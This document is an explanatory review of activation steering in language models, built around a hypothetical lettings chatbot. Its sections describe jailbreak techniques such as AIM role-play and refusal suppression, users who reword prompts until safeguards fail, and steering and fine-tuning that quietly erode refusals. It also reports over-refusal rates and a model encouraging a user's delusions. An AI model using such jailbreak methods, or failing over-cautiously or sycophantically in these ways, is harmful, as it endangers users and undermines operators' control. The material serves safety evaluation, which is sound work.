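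Part of the variation came from the layout of the test. Some directions worked better when the answer showing the trait was labelled A rather than B, or was "Yes" rather than "No". This bias appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training examples. It explained much of the variation for some traits but left most of it unexplained for others. A tenancy direction could also depend on something irrelevant, such as whether the tenant writes a question or a complaint.

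They also tested the directions after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Directions that had worked well before mostly still worked, though the effects were weaker on average. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, though this relationship was weak. If it holds more generally, steering will be least dependable when the operator wants the model to do something it doesn't normally do.

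Later work confirmed the main finding on one of the same models. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built directions for 36 traits from seven types of prompt. Every type had a positive effect on average, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% for the best trait to 50% for the worst.

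An edit can move a third of questions the wrong way without making a third of the answers wrong. If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.8, for example, the model almost certainly still chooses the same answer. Both studies also measured only a single token, so they don't show how such shifts add up over a paragraph. But the FLAS scores on open-ended answers also varied widely between instructions for the same concept, so the variation isn't limited to multiple choice.

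Braun and colleagues also found a warning sign that an engineer can check for before steering, which is training pairs whose differences point in very different directions. Each pair has one example with the trait and one without, and the steering direction is the average of the differences between their hidden states. If two pairs give differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1), the average is (4, 0). Both differences point nearly the same way as the average, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the pairs instead give (1, 5) and (1, −5), the average is (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.20. The method still produces a steering direction in this second case, but that direction describes neither pair well.

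Traits with high agreement had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, as did traits whose two groups of hidden states barely overlapped along the steering direction. For the lettings site, "how do I sue for my deposit?" and "can he come in without asking?" might differ from small talk in different ways, so a single averaged direction might work for neither. High agreement would be encouraging, but this is a correlation across traits in one model, so it can't guarantee that steering will work on any particular message.

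Directions for the same trait had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 when they came from different types of prompt, so some were almost at right angles to each other. Yet directions from each type of prompt steered about equally well on average. This result also fits poorly with the idea that each trait has a single direction.

### Is a concept a direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) notes that much work on steering implicitly assumes it. Chris Olah of Anthropic has split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a model represents two concepts together by adding their directions. The second is that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present.

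If both claims held exactly, and later layers preserved them, the same edit would have the same effect on every input. But the layers contain many operations like ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose x is the amount of v in a hidden state, and the later layers turn it into the following contribution to the logit of "court":

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 3)

An edit meant to raise the contribution adds 3 to x in three different messages. In the first, x was −5 and the contribution stays at 0. In the second, x was 0 and the contribution rises from 0 to 3, as intended. In the third, x was 4 and the contribution falls from 2 to −1, the opposite of what was intended. A real network combines thousands of such operations, and the rest of the conversation affects each of them.

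Tan and colleagues point out that local linearity in f is a weak property, because most functions are close to a straight line over a small enough range. Tests on inputs like the training examples can confirm local linearity, but steering that works on unfamiliar inputs requires f to be linear across the whole space of hidden states.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out to show that both of Olah's claims can fail in ordinary language models. In the first experiment, he trained a single direction to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to write about everyday subjects in a negative tone. At each strength, the direction steered the model towards one task and not the others. Increasing the strength therefore changed the model's behaviour instead of producing more of the same concept.

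The function f is a simple example of how this can happen. Starting from x = 0, an edit of strength 3 raises the logit by 3, and an edit of strength 6 leaves it at zero. If another set of operations raised a second word's logit most at strength 6 and hardly at all at 3, the same direction would favour the first word at strength 3 and the second at strength 6.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well for a different task. When he added them together, the model performed a third, unrelated task instead of either one. Three ReLU operations are enough to produce this behaviour. If x and y are the amounts of the two vectors, each either 0 or 1, ReLU(x − y) is positive only when the first vector is present alone, and ReLU(y − x) only when the second is. ReLU(x + y − 1) is 0 for either vector alone and 1 for both.

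Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector to make the wanted text more likely, with a penalty intended to limit other changes. He expects the objection that such vectors are unnatural and don't stand for concepts in the way that a difference of means or an autoencoder feature does. He sees no reason to call those alternatives more natural. He argues that an average over points in a space of thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

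This reply is fairly convincing for an operator. The best steering method in AxBench also used a trained direction, so an operator who wants the strongest steering will probably use a vector of the kind Hewitt studied.

The experiments don't show how often such behaviour arises by accident. Hewitt was looking for directions with strange properties, and he showed that they exist. An engineer who trains a vector to suppress tenancy law isn't looking for one that does something else at double strength, and may rarely get one. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors works well, that linear probes work, and that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear and that a sound definition of naturalness may exist. But he argues that linearity is too unreliable an assumption for safety work, where researchers should expect a network to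 process any edit in a complicated way and should put their effort into strong tests.

### Falling back, or landing elsewhere

Other work suggests that the layers respond to edits in a fairly orderly, though nonlinear, way. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) started by observing that models keep writing coherent text after crude edits. They propose that the layers pull disturbed hidden states back towards regions where hidden states from ordinary text lie. They call these regions basins, by analogy with a landscape in which water runs down to the nearest low point.

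To find basins, researchers moved a hidden state around a circle, keeping its length fixed, and measured how fast the output moved after several layers. The output moves slowly within a basin, where the layers squeeze nearby states together, and quickly at a barrier between basins, where they push states apart. Hidden states from real text tended to have barriers between them, while artificial states with similar statistics usually shared one basin. The artificial states came to behave more like real ones as they passed through further layers.

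In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusal and compliance each had a basin along the refusal direction. When the researchers pushed only the hidden state of the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused. The hidden states of the following tokens were also in the refusal basin, although the researchers had not edited them.

If this account is right, steering has to move the hidden state across the boundary between two basins, so its effect doesn't grow steadily with the strength of the edit. An edit that is too weak leaves the hidden state in its original basin, where the later layers undo much of the change, and one that is too strong may overshoot. Since hidden states start at different distances from the boundary, no single strength suits them all. Hewitt's four strengths might correspond to four regions along one line, although neither paper tests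 this.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore choose the strength separately for each hidden state. Their software searches along the steering direction for the low point of the next basin and sets the strength to reach it, up to a maximum. If it finds another basin only in the opposite direction, it makes no edit, because the researchers assume the state is already where it should be. In the rare cases with no second basin, it uses a fixed strength.

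The researchers tested this by switching Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, because a single token shows which script the model is using. The table gives the share of next tokens that were still not Chinese under greedy sampling. Punctuation and other neutral tokens don't count as failures. The researchers tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia text.

| How the strength is chosen | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
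|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Chosen for each hidden state | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each hidden state | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Compared with the tuned fixed strength, choosing the strength for each input cut failures by about a fifth on unfamiliar text but only slightly on Wikipedia. The last row shows the best result possible from adjusting the strength along this direction. Around 4% of tokens stayed non-Chinese at every strength, mostly where the model was halfway through an English word. Those inputs would need a different direction or an edit in a different place.

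So the variation that Tan and colleagues measured is partly a matter of calibration, and methods that respond to the input can reduce it. How much they would reduce it for a subject like tenancy law is unknown. A language switch shows up in every token, and Finlayson and colleagues measured only the next token. Legal advice has no distinct script and may not have a basin.

An engineer can also promise less about the edit when its strength is chosen at run time, though still more than with FLAS. The engineer knows the direction and the maximum strength beforehand, but the actual strength depends on how the layers behave around each hidden state.

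### Which guarantees depend on linearity

Several of the guarantees in the previous sections still hold despite these findings, because they don't depend on concepts being directions. Projection leaves none of v in the edited state, whatever v stands for. LiSeCo keeps a probe's score within its limit even if the later layers respond strangely. The split of a logit in Steerling-8B stays exact because the scoring step after the last layer is linear by construction. Masking a token doesn't involve hidden states.

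Other claims need linearity, and operators may rely on them without stating them.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Half the strength gives half the effect | The concept's effect grows in proportion to the edit |
| Two edits that work separately also work together | Their effects add up |
| An edit that works on test messages works on new ones | The later layers respond similarly across inputs |
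| A low probe score means that the text avoids the subject | The probe's direction captures everything that leads to the subject |
| Feedback keeps the error small | The layers are nearly linear close to the reference path |

Of these results, the bound from Skifstad and colleagues relies on the weakest assumption. It accounts for the curvature of the layers, so the layers need to be only approximately linear near the reference path, and an engineer can estimate how good that approximation is. Hewitt's results concern edits that may go well beyond such a region.

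A failure rate measured on finished replies doesn't depend on linearity either. If the lettings site tests 3,000 representative messages with one direction at one strength and finds no legal advice, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, however the network processes the edit. But the result covers only that direction at that strength. If the effects of edits added up, an operator with ten directions could test them one at a time. Hewitt's second experiment shows that operators can't rely on this. Ten directions that customers can switch on or off separately give 1,024 combinations, even if each strength is fixed.

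## What else changes when a concept is steered, and does control last?

Even steering along one direction at one tested strength can have unintended effects. Suppose the lettings site's tenancy edit makes the chatbot so cautious that it refuses to explain how to report a broken boiler. An engineer adds a second edit that makes it refuse less, tries some boiler questions and gets good answers. The engineer still doesn't know whether the chatbot is now more likely to answer questions it should refuse.

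### Three kinds of side effect

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an edit specific if it changes only the intended property. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. Control specificity means it keeps behaviour closely related to the target, so a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. Robustness specificity means it keeps this related behaviour even when given unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included checks of general specificity, two included at least partial checks of control specificity, and none included checks of robustness specificity.

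In their main test, they tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as explaining how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and five steering methods, including difference of means, a linear probe and ReFT-r1, the best steering method in AxBench. The training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that steering would preserve proper refusals. To check robustness, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

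As intended, the edits increased compliance with innocent requests like those in the training data, by 4 to 32 percentage points across all 20 combinations of model and method. The table shows how safety changed, as scored by a classifier on a scale where 1 is best. The changes are averages over the five methods.

| Model | Harmful requests, unsteered | Change | With jailbreaks, unsteered | Change |
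|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.04 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.14 |

Safety hardly changed on plainly worded harmful requests, but with jailbreaks it fell in all 20 combinations. One of the five methods removes from the edit any overlap with the direction for genuine refusal, yet safety still fell by 9 to 25 points with that method. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in Qwen's hidden states. Harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay close to harmless ones, so an edit that pushes harmless-looking requests towards compliance will also push these.

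The study shows that a model can pass an ordinary safety test after losing much of its resistance to jailbreaks. It doesn't show that steering is worse than the alternatives, because it compares steered models only with unsteered ones. Any change that makes a model more willing to answer, including retraining, might weaken that resistance in the same way.

Goyal and Daumé got the same result in a second task, where they steered models to prioritise a supplied text over their own memory. The lettings site might use this kind of steering if its help pages are newer than the model. The steered models could still answer from memory when they had no text, but irrelevant text misled them more easily.

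In Goyal and Daumé's tests, steering mostly preserved general abilities, but a trained direction cut Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, from 62% to 33%. Llama 3.1 8B also lost seven points on the same test, a sizeable drop even though it was not statistically significant. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reported far worse damage. Its steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance to the topic, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88. Steerling-8B's steered text also scored below its prompted text for quality. Much of the disagreement may come from how strongly each study steered. Goyal and Daumé chose a strength that balanced the wanted effect against lost refusals, which favours gentle edits.

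### How strong should the edit be?

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive a rule for how benefits and costs grow with the strength r. They measure alignment by a score B, the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, which runs from −1 to 1. They measure helpfulness by the probability P of a correct answer to an unrelated question. The result rests on three assumptions about the last hidden state, from which the model calculates its logits:

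- The edit moves this state a distance proportional to the strength, λr.
- For the message in question, each unit of that distance raises the logit of every acceptable answer, relative to every unacceptable one, by at least Δ.
- For unrelated questions, the movement adds random noise to the logits of the likeliest answers and favours neither right nor wrong ones.

The first two assumptions settle the benefit. Raising one logit relative to another by x multiplies the odds between them by eˣ, so the edit multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by at least e^(Δλr). Written in terms of the score, with B₀ for its value before steering, this becomes

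B ≥ tanh(½Δλr + artanh B₀)

The function tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. (The theorem as published leaves out the ½, which appears in the proof. The shape is the same either way.)

The cost grows differently because random noise partly cancels. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and the edit raises the logit of one by x and lowers that of the other by x. Their combined weight changes by a factor of (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, which is roughly 1 + x²/2 when x is small. With x = 0.1 the wrong answers gain only 0.5%, but with x = 1 they gain 54%. Since x is proportional to the strength, the loss starts out proportional to its square. In simplified form, the bound is

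P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + ½c²r²))

where P₀ is the probability before steering and c measures the noise per unit of strength.

Suppose the chatbot initially answers 25% of tenancy questions acceptably and 90% of other questions correctly. Suppose also that Δλ is 1 and c is 0.5, which are in line with the curves that Wolf and colleagues fitted to measurements on Llama 2 13B.

| Strength | Acceptable answers, at least | Correct answers elsewhere, at most |
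|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 | 48% | 89% |
| 2 | 71% | 86% |
| 4 | 95% | 75% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 50% |

The first unit of steering strength raises acceptable answers by about 23 points and loses about one point elsewhere. Raising the strength from 4 to 8 adds five points and loses 25 elsewhere. An engineer should raise the strength in small steps, measure both effects at each step, and stop when the next loss would matter more to the operator than the gain.

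However, the theorem doesn't prove that weak edits reduce performance only slightly. Its second formula gives a ceiling on performance, so the true loss can be larger than the formula suggests. The full version also contains a factor that loosens this ceiling. With the values Wolf and colleagues found, the ceiling in this example would not drop below the original 90% until the strength reached about 3. The evidence that weak edits do little harm comes from their measurements. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the models' usual response to harmful requests and racist statements, with a moderate loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

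Wolf and colleagues also conclude that a strong enough edit guarantees an aligned response, even to an adversarial prompt. This guarantee depends on their second assumption holding for that prompt. The assumption fails for any prompt that the edit moves the wrong way, as happened with about a third of the questions in tests by Braun and colleagues, and a stronger edit would make the result worse for such a prompt. Wolf and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing the average acceptable answer with the average unacceptable one, but the proof requires it to hold for the least favourable pair. They also prove a weaker result that tolerates some misplaced answers.

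### Keeping attention on the right words

Some of the damage can be traced to a particular mechanism and partly repaired. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. A head computes a list of numbers, called a query, for the current token and another list, called a key, for each earlier token. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, then turns the scores into weights the same way the model turns logits into probabilities.

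In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) study edits that add a steering vector to the query instead of the hidden state. Such an edit changes the attention weights only if it changes some scores more than others. For example, two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get 88% and 12% of the attention. If the edit changes both scores to 1, they get 50% each. In ordinary text, fewer than 30 tokens out of about 250 receive 80% of a head's attention, and steering tends to move attention from these tokens to the others. One steered model's output stated that a maths problem about pizza didn't give the price, although the question included it.

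Luo and colleagues first tried removing most of the edit's effect on attention, but that also removed most of the steering. Their more selective method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), uses a sample of ordinary tasks to find the directions that best separate the keys of the important tokens from those of the rest. It then projects those directions out of the steering vector, but only in the one-fifth of attention heads where the edit would shift attention most.

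On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary query steering cut the average score on four ability tests from about 60% to 27%. With the SKOP repair, the average was 55%. Arithmetic scores fell from 75.2% to 22.5% without SKOP and to 66.6% with it. SKOP kept over 95% of the steering effect, and Luo and colleagues report that it reduced the overall loss of ability by a factor of five to seven.

The unrepaired figures look especially bad because the researchers set the strength to maximise steering, however much ability the model lost. But SKOP also preserved more ability at the other strengths they tried. SKOP applies only to edits of the query. Adding a direction to the hidden state changes queries, keys and everything else the layer computes, so the harmful part is harder to isolate. The ability tests also don't show whether SKOP prevents the loss of resistance to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found.

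### Several edits at once

An engineer who steers two concepts has to consider how each edit affects the other concept. Suppose the tenancy direction is (1, 0) and the friendliness direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. If the engineer adds −4 times the tenancy direction and +3 times the friendliness direction, the amount of tenancy changes by −4 + 3 × 0.6 = −2.2, just over half the intended −4.

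Overlap can also undo an exact guarantee. For example, projecting the tenancy direction out of the hidden state (2, 1) leaves (0, 1). Projecting out friendliness next gives (−0.48, 0.36), which reintroduces a tenancy component of −0.48. The engineer can avoid this by removing both directions in one step, but only after noticing that the two edits act at the same place.

Directions at right angles avoid this problem but can still interfere in later layers, as Hewitt's summed vectors did. The combined edit is also larger than either edit alone. For example, edits of length 3 and 4 at right angles combine into one of length 5. If Wolf and colleagues' quadratic rule carries over, the loss of helpfulness is about the sum of the two separate losses. With the overlapping directions above, it would be more than 1.5 times that sum.

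Tests of combined edits have given mixed results. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) notes that some earlier studies reported destructive interference and others mild success. In its own tests, simply adding the edits together worked reliably for language, conciseness and compliance with forbidden requests, provided that each edit had the right layer and strength. Those attributes are largely unrelated, so the result may not hold for concepts that share much of their vocabulary, such as when an operator wants to suppress tenancy law while encouraging advice on consumer rights.

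*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that spreading the edits over different layers can compound the disruption to the hidden states, but also cites evidence that merging the vectors into one steers less effectively. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) estimates a new direction for the desired combination instead of assuming that directions can be stacked. That may work better, but an operator could need a separate direction for every combination it wants to offer.

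### Does the effect last through a conversation?

The software can apply an edit at every token throughout a conversation. The effect on the text can still fade or go wrong, because each reply depends on a growing history that includes earlier steered replies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) followed five AxBench concepts through 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept.

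| Method | First turn | Twentieth turn |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own steering method | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction at the top of the conversation | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, another steering method | 52% | 37% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |

Difference of means declined because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the best method, the concept appeared in 98% of replies by the end, up from 95%, so its decline came from worse writing. Five concepts on one model are too few to rank the methods firmly, but every method got worse, and the researchers had tuned the steering methods on the first turn. An operator who tests only opening questions would overestimate how well every method works.

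Training a steering method on multi-turn conversations can help its control last. *DIAL* (2026), which describes a learned steering method, put ten AxBench requests into a single conversation. From the second turn onwards, replies scored 0.65 lower on average than replies to the same requests asked separately. When the researchers trained the method with earlier turns placed before half of its examples, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, while the original version scored 0.75 at the tenth turn.

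A long input can weaken steering, even without a conversation. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its whole reply in quotation marks. With ordinary query steering, the model complied 88.5% of the time when the input was about 1,000 tokens long and 36.4% of the time at 16,000 tokens. With SKOP, compliance fell only from 84.6% to 71.6%. At the longer length, the model steered with SKOP found a fact hidden in the text 88.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for ordinary steering and 97.8% for the unsteered model. These results cover one model and one simple formatting rule.

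Brief steering can be enough to control a whole reply. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the final token of the prompt made a model begin with "Sorry" and keep refusing without further steering. Steering just the first few tokens kept most of the control and preserved more of the model's general ability than steering throughout. The lettings site could try steering only the start of each reply, which would keep most of the text free of side effects, but the rest of the reply would be unprotected if the opening words didn't determine how it continued.

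### Activation capping

A constant edit acts even when the model is behaving normally. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes an edit that acts only when the hidden state leaves its usual range. It is meant to keep a chat model in its default character, the helpful assistant, from which it can drift during a conversation.

To find a direction for this character, they had each of three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same questions while playing 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. They averaged the hidden states for each role, then subtracted the mean over all fully played roles from the mean for the model's ordinary answers. The result is the Assistant Axis, and a high value along it means the model is in its default character.

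They then measured this value in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. It stayed in the normal range when the user wanted help with code or writing, but fell when the user was in emotional difficulty or pressed the model about its own nature. The value after each reply depended mostly on the user's latest message, and a run of practical questions could bring the model back to its default character. Lower values were associated with more harmful answers, although the particular role also mattered.

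The edit, called activation capping, sets a floor τ on the value:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 10 and the state contains 7 units of v, the edit adds 3. If the state contains 12, the edit does nothing. For a direction of length one, this is the LiSeCo formula with a lower limit, and it gives the same edit-level guarantee. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data, which is close to the average for the default character. So the edit probably also changes many ordinary hidden states slightly. To be useful, it had to act on several neighbouring layers at once, eight of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

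Lu and colleagues report capping results for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to draw out harmful answers, capping cut the share of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the figures somewhat overstate how well capping works. Without steering, such prompts drew harmful answers from the three models between 65% and 89% of the time. A 60% cut would leave roughly 26% to 35% of answers harmful.

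There is less evidence on long conversations. The researchers replayed a few that had gone wrong, including one in which Qwen encouraged a user's delusions and others in which a model endorsed a distressed user's withdrawal from other people. With capping, the models hedged appropriately or suggested talking to someone. But the replays kept the user's messages fixed, so they don't show how a user would have reacted to the improved replies, and a few selected cases aren't enough to estimate a failure rate.

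The floor also depends on the language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's average default state lay below the English floor, and the gap tended to be wider for languages with less text on the web. A cap set in English would therefore alter normal replies to a tenant who writes in Swahili. These measurements are of hidden states, so they don't show how much the replies would suffer.

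Capping along this axis would not solve the lettings site's main problem, because a helpful assistant gives legal advice when a tenant asks for it. Lu and colleagues list "lawyer" among the roles nearest the default character. The site would need to cap a tenancy direction instead, which again raises the question of whether that direction captures the subject.

### Users who want the edit to fail

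All these tests use prompts written before the test began, but a hostile user can see which messages the chatbot refuses and adjust the next one. A good score on known prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence tuned on them will work against inputs written to defeat it. Goyal and Daumé say the obvious remedy for their own result is to include jailbreaks when tuning the edit, but that the improvement may not extend to new attacks. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists brittleness against users who adapt as an open problem for runtime methods in general, not just steering.

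Anyone with the access needed to steer a model towards safety can also steer it away from safety.

This limits what the lettings site can learn from a measured failure rate. The figure of one in a thousand from 3,000 clean test replies doesn't cover a tenant who keeps rewording a question until the chatbot gives advice. The site should add every successful attempt it discovers to its tests, but the new failure rate will still cover only messages people have already sent.

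## How does it compare with training the model to behave?

The operator could instead use the same failed replies to retrain the model. Guide Labs claims that steering can work better. In March 2026 it reported that editing concepts inside Steerling-8B cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, from 80% to 29%, and that this was a bigger effect than fine-tuning a model on 10,000 examples.

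### The 80% to 29% result

Guide Labs tested two kinds of edit. Concept suppression identifies the concepts that are active while the model writes a harmful answer and weakens them. Response steering runs a reply the operator wants, such as "I cannot help with that", through the model, records how active each concept is, and replaces the pattern produced by a harmful prompt with the recorded one. In one published example, the model answered a question about making an explosive from household materials with a list of ingredients before the edit and refused afterwards.

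The test prompts came from WildGuard, a public dataset, and covered weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The rate of harmful answers fell sharply, from 80% to 29%, but 29% is still far too high for an operator to guarantee safe behaviour. Someone who tried five such prompts at random would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

The comparison with fine-tuning is weak because the fine-tuned model was Meta's LLaMA-8B, a different model from the steered one. The post's text doesn't give LLaMA-8B's attack success rate before or after fine-tuning. If the rate had fallen from 95% to 35%, fine-tuning would have prevented more harmful answers than concept control did, yet still ended with a higher attack success rate. The text doesn't give the number of prompts either. With 100 prompts, sampling error alone would put the steered model's true rate anywhere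 between about 20% and 38%; with 1,000, the range would be 26% to 32%. Both models were also base models, whereas the lettings site would start from an instruction-tuned model that already declines many such requests, so it would have less to gain.

It is also unclear which edit produced the 29%. Guide Labs attributes it to the two edits together in the main text, but to each of them separately in the chart caption. The difference matters because the edits have different weaknesses. Suppression fails when other concepts also represent the same subject. Response steering avoids that problem, but it pushes the model towards a refusal whatever the prompt was, so it needs a separate mechanism to determine when to apply it. Guide Labs gives no figure for how often the edited model refused harmless requests, and the attack success rate doesn't measure this, since a program that refused every message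 would score zero.

### Training and steering on the same models

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared training and steering more fairly. They applied both methods to the same three instruction-tuned models, with the same number of examples from the same safety dataset, and attacked the resulting models with the same prompts.

Their training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to one prompt, where one answer is better than the other. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better answer, minus the amount by which it has raised that of the worse one. The loss for the pair is

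loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−βm)))

The constant β sets how large the difference m must be for the loss to become small. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 at the start, when m is 0, to 0.13 when m reaches 20. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes across many tokens can add up to 20. Training adjusts whichever weights make the better answer more likely, so nobody has to find a direction for the concept. A steering method has to work through an edit of a fixed form, often at a single layer.

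The three steering methods were difference of means, a probe's direction, and the flow-based method behind FLAS. Guan and colleagues combined harmful requests with two well-known jailbreaks, AIM and refusal suppression. AIM has the model play an amoral character, and refusal suppression forbids the phrases that models normally use to refuse. They also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model declined. Then they fine-tuned the models on ordinary, harmless instructions and repeated the tests. Each table cell gives the rate before and after that extra fine-tuning, averaged over the three models.

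| Method | AIM attack success | Refusal-suppression attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |
| Difference of means | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe direction | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |

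Before the extra fine-tuning, DPO and flow-based steering each raised over-refusal by seven to eight points. DPO cut the success of AIM attacks by 93%, and flow-based steering cut it by 25%. The two simpler methods made almost no difference. Flow-based steering also lowered the average MMLU score from 65.9% to 61.6%, while DPO lowered it by less than a point. On a programming test, however, DPO lost about three points and flow-based steering gained nearly five.

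These results agree with AxBench, where fine-tuning also beat the best steering method on average, although the task there was to insert a concept. Guan and colleagues caution that some of the experiments are single training runs and that the attacks were fixed in advance. DPO's rates of 2.7% and 1.7% are therefore for two known jailbreaks and may be much worse against a user who adapts.

Steering compared better with DPO when examples were scarce. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, DPO improved steadily with more training pairs, while difference of means and the probe direction hardly changed. Flow-based steering sometimes matched or beat DPO when both had only a small set of carefully filtered pairs. The lettings site might have only a few hundred tenancy questions to work with, so steering has its best chance here, but the site would need to check the result on a larger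 model.

Guan and colleagues also trained each method on one kind of harm, such as cybercrime, and tested it on others. DPO usually made the model safer in general. Directions found by difference of means or a probe transferred poorly and could even make the model less safe overall. Broad transfer helps when the aim is general safety, but it might be a nuisance for the lettings site, because a model trained to decline tenancy disputes could start declining questions about boilers too.

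A steering direction can also come straight from the model's weights, without any examples. Each of the thousands of neurons in a layer adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these vectors as steering directions. They chose neurons partly by reading the passages that activate them most, and found that the vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained steering methods, such as vectors fitted to labelled examples. The finding could make steering easier to set up, but it does not show that steering works as well as training the model itself.

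### What the next update does to both

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the DPO-trained models further on only harmless material, yet this raised the success rate of AIM attacks from 2.7% to 43.6%, slightly above the rate for the untreated models. An operator who trains a model to be safe and later fine-tunes it on, say, property listings could lose much of that safety without noticing.

The untreated models also got worse, so part of the loss is unrelated to DPO. Compared with untreated models given the same update, DPO still cut the success of AIM attacks by 41%, though the reduction had been 93% before the update. For flow-based steering, the reduction fell from 25% to 18%. DPO therefore lost more of its effect but remained the safer choice. Its advantage was wider under refusal suppression, where it cut attack success by 62%, compared with 9% for flow-based steering.

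Updating a model can weaken steering even though the steering software runs outside the weights. The edit stays the same, but the network around it changes. Guan and colleagues kept the old steering vectors after the update and did not repeat the DPO. Estimating new vectors or repeating the DPO might recover some of the loss, and estimating a vector is usually quicker.

Persona vectors are one proposal for such a repair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as directions for character traits, which software extracts from a written description of each trait, again by taking a difference of means. Fine-tuning can shift a model's character in unwanted ways, and the textbook suggests that adding the trait's vector with a negative strength could correct the shift afterwards without more training. The vectors can also show when a trait is growing.

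The results above give some reason for caution about the correction. Difference of means is the same kind of estimate, and after the update AIM attacks still succeeded 73.9% of the time with it, against 73.5% with no steering. A fresh persona vector might work better, because Guan and colleagues took their vectors from the models before the update, and because resisting a jailbreak is a different task from suppressing a trait such as flattery. However, strong edits with a fresh vector would also damage other abilities.

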